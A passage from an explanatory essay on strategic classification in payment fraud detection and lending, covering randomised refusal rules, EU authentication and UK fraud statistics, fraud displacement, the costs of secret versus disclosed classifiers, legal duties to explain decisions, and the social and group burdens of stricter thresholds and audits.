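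Consider a game in which the bank sees only the amount of a payment. A thief gains the full amount if the payment passes and nothing if the bank refuses it. The bank wants to limit the thief's average gain to €100 per attempt. With a fixed rule, it has to refuse every payment above €100. But it can achieve the same limit by refusing a larger payment of amount *A* with probability 1 − 100/*A*:

| Amount | Fixed rule: chance of refusal | Fixed rule: thief's average gain | Random rule: chance of refusal | Random rule: thief's average gain |
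|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0% | €100 | 0% | €100 |
| €200 | 100% | €0 | 50% | €100 |
| €500 | 100% | €0 | 80% | €100 |
| €1,000 | 100% | €0 | 90% | €100 |

The thief can't average more than €100 under either rule, but the random rule refuses fewer payments from honest customers. If honest customers make 1,000 payments of each of the four amounts, the fixed rule refuses 3,000 of the 4,000 and the random rule about 2,200.

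Roussillon and Loiseau prove in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* that the best strategy has this form in a much wider class of games, including ones with many features and several types of attacker. The defender has to choose only one number for each type of attacker, the average gain *G* it will allow.

They illustrated the result with a public dataset of European card payments from 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. Their simulation replaced the recorded frauds with a thief who could choose any amount, and assumed that refusing an honest payment costs the bank a fixed share of its value. When that share was 0.6%, the bank refused a €700 payment with a probability of about 0.9. When it was 7.4%, the probability fell to about 0.1. The formula 1 − *G*/*A* implies that the thief could average about €70 per attempt in the first case and €630 in the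 second.

These limits balance fraud losses against the cost of false alarms. If the bank raises *G* by one euro, it loses one more euro on each attack but saves a little on every honest payment larger than *G*. At the best *G*, the two amounts are equal, so the share of honest payments above *G* equals the number of frauds per honest payment divided by the cost of a false alarm. That share is 0.00172/0.006, or about 29%, in the first case and about 2% in the second. Because fraud is rare, even a modest cost per false alarm leads the bank to let most large payments through.

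Roussillon and Loiseau say that the simulation is not a design ready for use. One problem is that a thief may be able to try again. If the bank refuses a €500 payment with 80% probability and makes a fresh random choice each time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten attempts will pass. The bank would need to make one random choice per card and keep to it, or block the card after a refusal. Even then, a thief with many stolen cards could average €100 per card.

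Random decisions can also discourage loan applicants from gaming a score. In the earlier example, approval was worth $500 and a fake point cost $10, so faking a point is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of approval by more than 2 percentage points. Suppose the lender raises that chance steadily from zero at a score of 570 to 100% at 630. Each extra point then adds 1.7 percentage points, worth about $8, so nobody fakes any. Braverman and Garg (2020) study such rules for a single feature in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*. They measure a rule by its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming it, and prove that when manipulation costs are simple, the best rule gives nobody a reason to change their features.

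But a qualified applicant with a true score of 610 now has a one-in-three chance of refusal, while another applicant with the same record may get the loan. The lender can't give the refused applicant a reason that doesn't apply equally to both, because it refused this person only to discourage other people from cheating. Braverman and Garg note that the law may require lenders to treat identical applicants identically.

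They also identify a problem with the lender's own incentives. Once nobody fakes points, the scores are accurate, and the lender would make fewer mistakes by approving everyone above 600. If applicants expect that, they will start faking points again. Competition is also a problem, because an unqualified applicant with a one-in-three chance of approval at each of ten lenders, all drawing independently, has a 98% chance of at least one approval.

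Braverman and Garg suggest making the features themselves noisier, for example by restricting the information that lenders receive. A lender can more easily commit to not having information than to ignoring it. Noisier features improve accuracy in some of their examples, but equally qualified people can still get different decisions by chance.

Randomness is easier to justify when the unlucky customer only has to complete an extra check. If a bank asks for a code from the customer's phone on a random half of €200 payments, the check delays an honest customer by half a minute but stops a thief who doesn't have the phone.

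### Extra verification

European Union law requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. Customers have to prove their identity in two of three ways, using something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). When they pay remotely, the resulting code is valid only for that amount and that recipient. A stolen card number is no longer enough to make these payments, and a thief who intercepts the code can't use it to send the money elsewhere.

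Among card payments within the European Economic Area in 2024, the fraud rate was twice as high without strong authentication as with it, according to the EBA and ECB. For payments to recipients outside the area, where the law may not require strong authentication, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times by number. Payment providers choose which payments to exempt, so the payments with and without authentication may differ in other ways that affect fraud. The published data begin in 2022, two years after the requirement took effect, so they don't cover fraud before it.

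One way fraudsters respond is to look for payments that don't need the extra check, such as those that a provider's own risk analysis has cleared. In 2024, the remote card payments that providers exempted as low-risk had a fraud rate of 0.08% to 0.09% by value, about the same as the rate for all remote card payments (0.091%). The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters target payments likely to qualify for common exemptions, and that some keep the amounts low to qualify. The average fraudulent card payment was €76.

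Fraudsters can also use the card abroad. Card payments to recipients outside the area had a fraud rate about 17 times that of domestic payments and accounted for 30% of card fraud by value.

Credit transfers show the opposite pattern, with more fraud among strongly authenticated transfers than among exempt ones. The EBA and ECB attribute this partly to the exemptions, many of which cover low-risk transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts. Strong authentication also can't stop a customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to pay, because the customer has the right phone and password and approves the amount and recipient they intend. Such payments rose from 57% of credit-transfer fraud by value in the first half of 2022 to 76% in the second half of 2024. In a press release, the EBA (2025) concludes that strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed for, but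 that manipulation of payers needs new defences.

### Did fraud fall or move?

When a defence makes one kind of fraud harder, criminals may switch to another, which researchers call displacement. A bank that measures only the kind it defended against would count displaced fraud as prevented.

UK figures fit the same pattern as the European ones. Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*, citing the banking association UK Finance. Losses from unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment, fell by 5%, while losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is deceived into making it, rose by 19%. Within that category, investment scam losses rose by 40% to a record £221.5 million.

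The published totals and percentages allow a rough estimate of the change in each kind of fraud:

| | Previous year | Latest year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **European Economic Area, 2023 to 2024** | | | |
| Credit transfers, payer manipulated | €1.32bn | €1.86bn | +€0.54bn |
| Other credit-transfer fraud | €0.71bn | €0.65bn | −€0.06bn |
| Card fraud | €1.25bn | €1.30bn | +€0.05bn |
| **United Kingdom, 2024 to 2025** | | | |
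| Payments victims were deceived into making | £484m | £576m | +£92m |
| Unauthorised fraud | £740m | £703m | −£37m |

Manipulation of payers accounts for about 90% of the €602 million increase in all European payment fraud. In both places, fraud that relies on deceiving the customer grew much faster than other fraud.

Displacement probably explains part of this, but the falls are too small to account for the rises. Even if the whole £37 million fall in unauthorised fraud in the UK had moved to deception, it would explain less than half of the £92 million increase. Deception may have become more profitable for other reasons, such as better tools or easier access to victims online. Unauthorised fraud might also have grown without the banks' defences, and the criminals who would have committed it may have turned to scams instead. Annual totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart,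 because they don't show what individual criminals did.

The longer UK record does not show a steady shift. Losses from deceived payments were £583.2 million in 2021, slightly more than in 2025, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. These cases fell by 20% in 2024, which UK Finance attributed to better detection and public awareness, as the consumer group Which? reported in *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*. The number of cases and the amount lost can also change at different rates. In 2025, confirmed cases of all payment fraud rose by 11% to a record 4.06 million, according to Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026), while losses rose by only 4%. One victim can account for several cases, since UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts a person who loses money from two cards as two cases.

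Fraud may also be shifting between types of payment that victims are tricked into making. UK banks now have to reimburse many victims of these scams, but the requirement doesn't cover transfers within the same bank or to other countries. Which? pointed to a sharp rise in these transfers in 2025, possibly because banks work harder to stop payments they would have to refund. Many claims fall outside the requirement. Data from the UK's payments regulator, PSR (2026), show about 438,300 claims in the year to March 2026, of which 301,500 were eligible for reimbursement.

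Faster payments give criminals another opportunity. In the European countries with complete data, the number of instant transfers rose by 98% between 2022 and 2024, while the number of fraudulent ones rose by 175%. The total value of fraudulent transfers rose by 59%, compared with 74% for all instant transfers, and the average fraudulent transfer became smaller.

Since October 2025, most payment providers in the euro area have had to check before a transfer whether the recipient's name matches the account. This should stop some deceptions, but it came too late to affect the 2024 figures. A scammer could respond by warning the victim to expect a mismatch, or by recruiting someone with a suitable name to receive the money.

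About two-thirds of UK scams begin on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud*. The sender's bank therefore usually can't see the deception, only a familiar customer making a payment. The receiving account may look more unusual, for example if it is new or has suddenly begun collecting money from strangers and passing it on. A scammer can coach one victim to answer the bank's questions, but has much less control over what other victims report about the same account.

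## Who gains and who loses when classifiers are kept secret or made stricter?

Many defences against gaming involve hiding the classifier's rule or making it stricter, which can also harm honest people. A bank that keeps its fraud rules secret can't easily tell a cardholder why it refused a payment. A lender that raises its threshold to offset gaming also raises it for people who would have repaid.

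### Arguments for and against secrecy

The case for secrecy is that people game a rule more accurately when they know it. In the Kenyan phone experiment, disclosure raised the error by about 9% even when the researchers switched to a rule that's harder to manipulate. A card thief who doesn't know the bank's rules has to use up stolen cards to learn them.

One objection to secrecy is that outsiders can often learn a classifier from its decisions, as Hardt and colleagues warned. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA project collected data from volunteers to reconstruct the secret score of SCHUFA, a credit bureau. Another objection is that people are owed reasons. An applicant who doesn't know what counted against them can't tell whether the lender relied on a mistake in their file. Secrecy can also mislead honest applicants, who may spend money changing the wrong thing.

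The last objection matters much more for credit than for card fraud. A cardholder can shop without knowing how the fraud detector works, and only a thief needs to know. But if a lender raises its threshold because it expects everyone to inflate their scores, a good applicant has to know the threshold.

### How secrecy can make a lender less accurate

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that chooses a threshold to withstand gaming and then keeps it secret. The lender assumes that applicants will respond almost as if they knew the threshold, but they respond to an estimate of it based on what happened to people they know.

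In the earlier example, approval is worth $500, a fake point costs $10, and applicants with a true score of at least 600 are qualified. The results depend on both the threshold and what applicants believe it to be:

| Lender's threshold | Threshold applicants believe in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 650 | 650 (the lender publishes it) | Approves the right people |
| 650 | 640 | Refuses every qualified applicant from 600 to 649 |
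| 650 | 660 | Refuses qualified applicants from 600 to 610 |
| 600 | 600 (the lender publishes it) | Approves unqualified applicants from 551 to 599 |
| 600 | 590 | Approves the right people |

In the second row, a ten-point mistake ruins the lender's plan, because qualified applicants buy enough points to reach 640 and the lender refuses them all. In the last row, a similar mistake happens to help the lender, because unqualified applicants stop at 590. If they believed the threshold was 620, those with true scores above 570 would still get loans.

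Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error rate with a secret rule minus the error rate with the same rule made public. It can be negative, as in the last row. They prove that it must be positive if the share of people who would pass under the public rule but fail under the secret one is more than twice the public rule's error rate.

Suppose the public rule is wrong about 5% of applicants, and secrecy causes the lender to refuse 15% of applicants whom it would otherwise have approved. At most 5% of applicants can be unqualified people whom the public rule approved by mistake. So at least 10% are qualified people refused because of secrecy, which means secrecy creates at least twice as many errors as it corrects.

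The researchers also simulated applicants using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. Each applicant learned from a sample of other people's features and loan decisions, then adjusted six features, including credit utilisation and the amount requested. When the samples were small, secrecy reduced the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples per applicant, secrecy still reduced accuracy by about 4 points. At that sample size, many applicants moved in the right direction but stopped short of the threshold.

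When applicants had only small samples from which to infer the secret rule, the lender refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under a public rule. Applicants with few contacts would therefore be disadvantaged. In simulations that used Prosper's real social network, one user qualified without changing anything, but nearly all her contacts had been refused. She misjudged the rule, changed her features and lost the loan. The simulations treated Prosper's risk scores as the true classes, so they do not show how many of these people would have repaid.

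The result depends on the lender not knowing what applicants believe about its rule. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender that could predict those beliefs could account for them and learn a good rule again. A lender that keeps its rule secret would therefore need to study what applicants wrongly believe about it.

### Disclosing part of the rule

A lender can also publish partial information about its rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), the lender announces a set of possible rules that must include the real one. Applicants start with the same beliefs about how likely each rule is, discard the rules outside the set, and make the change with the best expected return.

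One of their examples can be restated in loan scores. The lender's threshold is 605, but it tells applicants only that the threshold is either 595 or 605. Applicants think there is a 90% chance that it is 595 and a 10% chance that it is 605. Raising a score from 595 to 605 costs $100 but adds only 10 percentage points to the perceived chance of approval, which is worth $50. Unqualified applicants therefore stop at 595 and are rejected. Qualified applicants who start between 600 and 605 need at most five more points, so they pay for them and are approved.

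This lender makes no mistakes, and no qualified applicant pays more than $50, but unqualified applicants spend up to $450 each on points that don't help them. Its announcement is true, yet it works because applicants put most of their trust in the wrong threshold. If the lender announced 605, everyone above 555 would get a loan. Announcing 650 would prevent that, but qualified applicants would then have to pay up to $500. (In Cohen and colleagues' version, no score can go above the threshold in use, so the lender can't raise it.)

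A vaguer announcement could prevent all of this spending. Suppose applicants think that every approval threshold from 570 to 630 is equally likely. An extra point then seems worth only about $8, as it did under random approval, so nobody pays $10 for it. The lender can set the threshold at 600 and approve exactly the right people. Applicants with the same score also get the same decision, which random approval doesn't guarantee.

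The weakness is that the real threshold never changes, so applicants who compare results will notice that 601 passes and 599 fails. Cohen and colleagues study a single announcement to people with given beliefs, so their model doesn't include this learning.

When a lender uses a single score and a threshold at least as strict as the true cut-off, it can be proved that full disclosure minimises the share of qualified applicants refused, and that saying nothing lets through no more unqualified applicants than full disclosure does, and sometimes fewer. The choice therefore depends partly on which mistake matters more, and a partial announcement can be more accurate than either full disclosure or silence.

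Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume more cautious applicants, who make a change only if it guarantees approval under every rule the lender has said is possible. If such applicants heard that the threshold was 595 or 605, they would aim for 605, and the lender would gain nothing from its vagueness. Ambiguity is more useful when there are several features. In their example, a firm will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms but won't say which. Candidates who are good at only one have to learn the other too, and may decide it isn't worth the effort.

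In Hikri and Rosenfeld's model, a regulator limits how vague the firm can be about its rule. If the rule stays the same, adding to the possible rules applicants must consider can only make it harder for them to be sure of passing. But a firm with more freedom may choose a different rule, so allowing more vagueness doesn't always leave applicants worse off. Hikri and Rosenfeld tested this only with simulated responses. A regulator would need to know whether real applicants tend to take chances or insist on being sure they will pass.

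### Secrecy when the rule keeps changing

If a lender often changes its rule, applicants may know last year's threshold but not this year's. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies this case. In its model, applicants arrive one at a time and respond to a weighted average of past rules. The lender sees each applicant's true class after deciding and can then correct the rule.

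In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the lender's mistakes by one of two factors, depending on the circumstances. The first is how long applicants remember old rules. They keep responding to those rules for a while after the lender corrects its rule, so the correction takes longer to work. If each rule counts 90% as much as the one that replaced it, this factor is about ten. The second factor is the largest number of different true profiles that applicants can disguise as the same profile.

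These limits describe the worst possible sequence of applicants and don't predict how a typical bank would do. Shao and colleagues also assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly and that the lender never decides at random. A lender that already knew the perfect rule and always used it would make no mistakes, with or without secrecy, so the result should concern lenders that are still learning, especially those that retrain often.

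All these models concern people who may be qualified. They give a bank little reason to publish its fraud rules, because the bank doesn't need thieves to judge its threshold accurately.

### Legal duties to explain a decision

The law also treats credit and fraud differently. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Under Regulation B, the lender has to name the main factors, such as high credit utilisation, and can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low. It doesn't have to publish the factors' weights or the threshold.

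The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that lenders can't avoid this duty to give reasons for a denial by using a model too complex to explain. The agency can withdraw such guidance, but only Congress can repeal the duty, because it is in the statute. Giving reasons is partial disclosure in Cohen and colleagues' terms, since an applicant learns what to change but not by how much. The applicant could still fall short, as the simulated applicants on Prosper did.

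Regulation B generally does not treat a declined card payment at a shop as a refusal of credit, so the cardholder has no similar right to reasons. European payment law, by contrast, requires a provider that refuses a payment order to tell the customer and, if possible, explain why, unless another law forbids it. For example, money-laundering law bars a bank from revealing that it has reported a customer to the authorities as suspicious, so an honest customer can lose an account without learning why.

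In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on how much a credit-scoring company has to explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. The credit-scoring company could explain how far different data would have changed the result, but handing over a formula would not be enough.

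Good applicants can learn from such an explanation how much they need to improve, but dishonest ones can also learn how much to fake. The court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body, not the company, then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, but not systems used to detect financial fraud. High-risk systems need risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, and people seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

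The exception reflects the difference between thieves and applicants, but the two can be hard to tell apart. A model that predicts which borrowers will never make a single payment could be a credit score or a fraud detector, depending on whether the lender thinks those borrowers are poor or dishonest. Data protection law also still applies, so a customer may have a right to an explanation if a fully automated fraud decision seriously affects them, although national law can restrict that right.

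### What a stricter threshold costs good applicants

A lender that publishes its rule can still harm qualified applicants by making the rule stricter. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measures this harm as social burden, the average, over all qualified people, of the lowest cost each would have to incur to be approved. That cost is zero for anyone who already passes, and it counts even if the person never incurs it.

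When the lender raises its threshold from 600 to 650, qualified applicants with true scores from 600 to 649 must buy 1 to 50 points. If each point costs $10 and scores are evenly spread, they pay about $250 each on average. If they make up a fifth of all qualified applicants, the social burden is about $50 per qualified applicant. This money doesn't go to the lender, and spending it doesn't make anyone more likely to repay.

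Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. Any classifier that is more accurate against gaming than the best ordinary rule must increase the social burden. They assume that looking like a worse risk takes no money or effort, and that looking like a better one takes progressively more. They also treat every change as gaming, but if applicants reached 650 by paying down debts and became safer borrowers, the burden might be worthwhile.

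The lender doesn't have to choose one extreme or the other. Suppose there is one applicant at each score:

| Threshold | Unqualified applicants approved | Qualified applicants who must buy points | Total cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 49 | 0 | $0 |
| 625 | 24 | 25 | $3,250 |
| 650 | 0 | 50 | $12,750 |

Raising the threshold to 625 prevents about half the bad approvals for about a quarter of the total cost. Raising it another 25 points, to 650, costs good applicants almost three times as much because more of them have to buy points and each has to buy more. Whether 625 is better overall depends on what a bad loan costs, but a lender that looks only at its own accuracy will choose 650.

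Milli and colleagues recommend a threshold between the extremes, especially where qualified people are desperate. After a disaster, for example, a strict rule for aid may shut out people in need, while a lenient one wastes scarce supplies on those who game it. They also suggest raising a threshold gradually if people need time to learn how to game it, because starting with the strictest rule would burden honest people before much gaming had begun.

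### When some people pay more than others

The burden of meeting a stricter threshold may fall mainly on people who are already disadvantaged. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A higher threshold therefore places a larger average burden on Black borrowers who repay than on white borrowers who repay, even if gaining a point is equally hard for everyone. The scores and repayments are real, but the researchers assumed how hard it is to change a score.

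The gap widens further if raising a score by one point costs one group more. Suppose two groups have identical scores, but each point costs the second group twice as much. At any threshold, the second group's burden is double the first's, so raising the threshold widens the gap in dollars.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies a lender that must use one rule for both groups. Unless one rule happens to classify everyone correctly, every rule the lender could sensibly choose makes mistakes that favor people who can game it easily. It approves some of them who are unqualified and refuses some qualified people who can't game it easily. In the earlier example with two prices, a lender with a threshold of 675 likewise approved unqualified applicants who paid $5 a point and refused qualified ones who paid $10.

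The lender in this model knows everyone's costs and has no prejudice against either group. More data would not remove the errors as long as the lender can't tell the groups apart or isn't allowed to treat them differently. Hu and colleagues give the example of test preparation, which can raise a student's exam score without making them better prepared for college. A university that relies on the score will favour students who can afford a preparation course.

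Subsidising the disadvantaged group seems an obvious remedy, but Hu and colleagues found cases in which it makes both groups worse off. In the example with two prices, suppose the lender especially dislikes refusing good applicants, so it sets the threshold at 650. It then pays half the cost of each point for the $10 group. Everyone now pays $5, and the lender can raise the threshold to 700 and classify everyone correctly. These are the costs to qualified applicants:

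| True score | $10 group before the subsidy | $10 group after the subsidy | $5 group before | $5 group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 610 | $400 | $450 | $200 | $450 |
| 630 | $200 | $350 | $100 | $350 |
| 650 | $0 | $250 | $0 | $250 |
| 690 | $0 | $50 | $0 | $50 |

The subsidy makes each point cheaper, but applicants need many more points to meet the higher threshold. Unqualified people in the $5 group lose their loans, and those in the $10 group never had any. Only the lender gains, provided it saves more on bad loans than it spends on the subsidy. This result depends on the lender responding with a stricter rule, and Hu and colleagues don't claim that every subsidy leads to it. A regulator could therefore pair a subsidy with a limit on the threshold.

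*Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022) shows that equal approval rates don't guarantee equal burdens either. Suppose a lender approves 60% of each of two groups, and raising a score by one point costs $10. If the people it refuses in one group are ten points short and those in the other are 60 points short, the first need $100 each to pass and the second need $600. The paper adds a limit on this gap to the usual fairness requirements. In tests on credit score and census income data, the limit reduced the burden on the minority group.

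Some researchers defend part of what others call gaming, because a person may change a feature to correct a wrong decision. Their example is Black activists on social media who have to reword harmless posts that automatic moderation would otherwise suppress. Rewording doesn't change whether a post is harmful, but it makes the classifier more likely to classify it correctly. A platform that made such changes harder could block honest people along with those it was trying to stop.

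### The cost of false alarms

Fraud detectors burden honest customers differently, because these customers usually can't avoid a false alarm by preparing for it. Someone who makes 500 payments a year can expect one of them to trigger a false alarm if the false positive rate is 0.2%. The inconvenience may be small if the bank sends a text message, but much greater if it closes the account that receives the customer's wages.

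The false-alarm rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed among customers. Suppose 10,000 honest customers make 100 payments each and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the payments. That could mean one false alarm per customer, or ten each for 1,000 customers who travel often or share a device. A bank that counts only wrongly flagged payments would see no difference, so it should also count how many customers it flags repeatedly.

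Complaints undercount these errors because many customers pay with another card instead. Direct checks are more informative and have found substantial errors in bot detection on websites and on Twitter. A bank that tracks fraud by letting through a random sample of payments it would otherwise refuse can also use that sample to estimate how often it refuses honest customers.

Audits can reduce the need for a stricter threshold, but they can also harm innocent applicants. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a firm that checks some applicants and penalises those it believes have cheated. If cheating is worth $500, a 50% chance of a $1,000 penalty deters it as much as a 5% chance of a $10,000 penalty. The firm prefers rare checks with severe penalties.

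The best policy for society is more moderate because some of the accused are innocent. The model assumes that the harm of a false accusation grows with the square of the penalty, so a penalty ten times as large does 100 times as much harm to each innocent person accused. Even with a tenth as many checks, the total harm is ten times as great. These results are simulated, but the argument holds whenever doubling a penalty more than doubles the harm. A bank makes the same choice as this firm when it closes accounts on weak evidence instead of asking more customers for proof.
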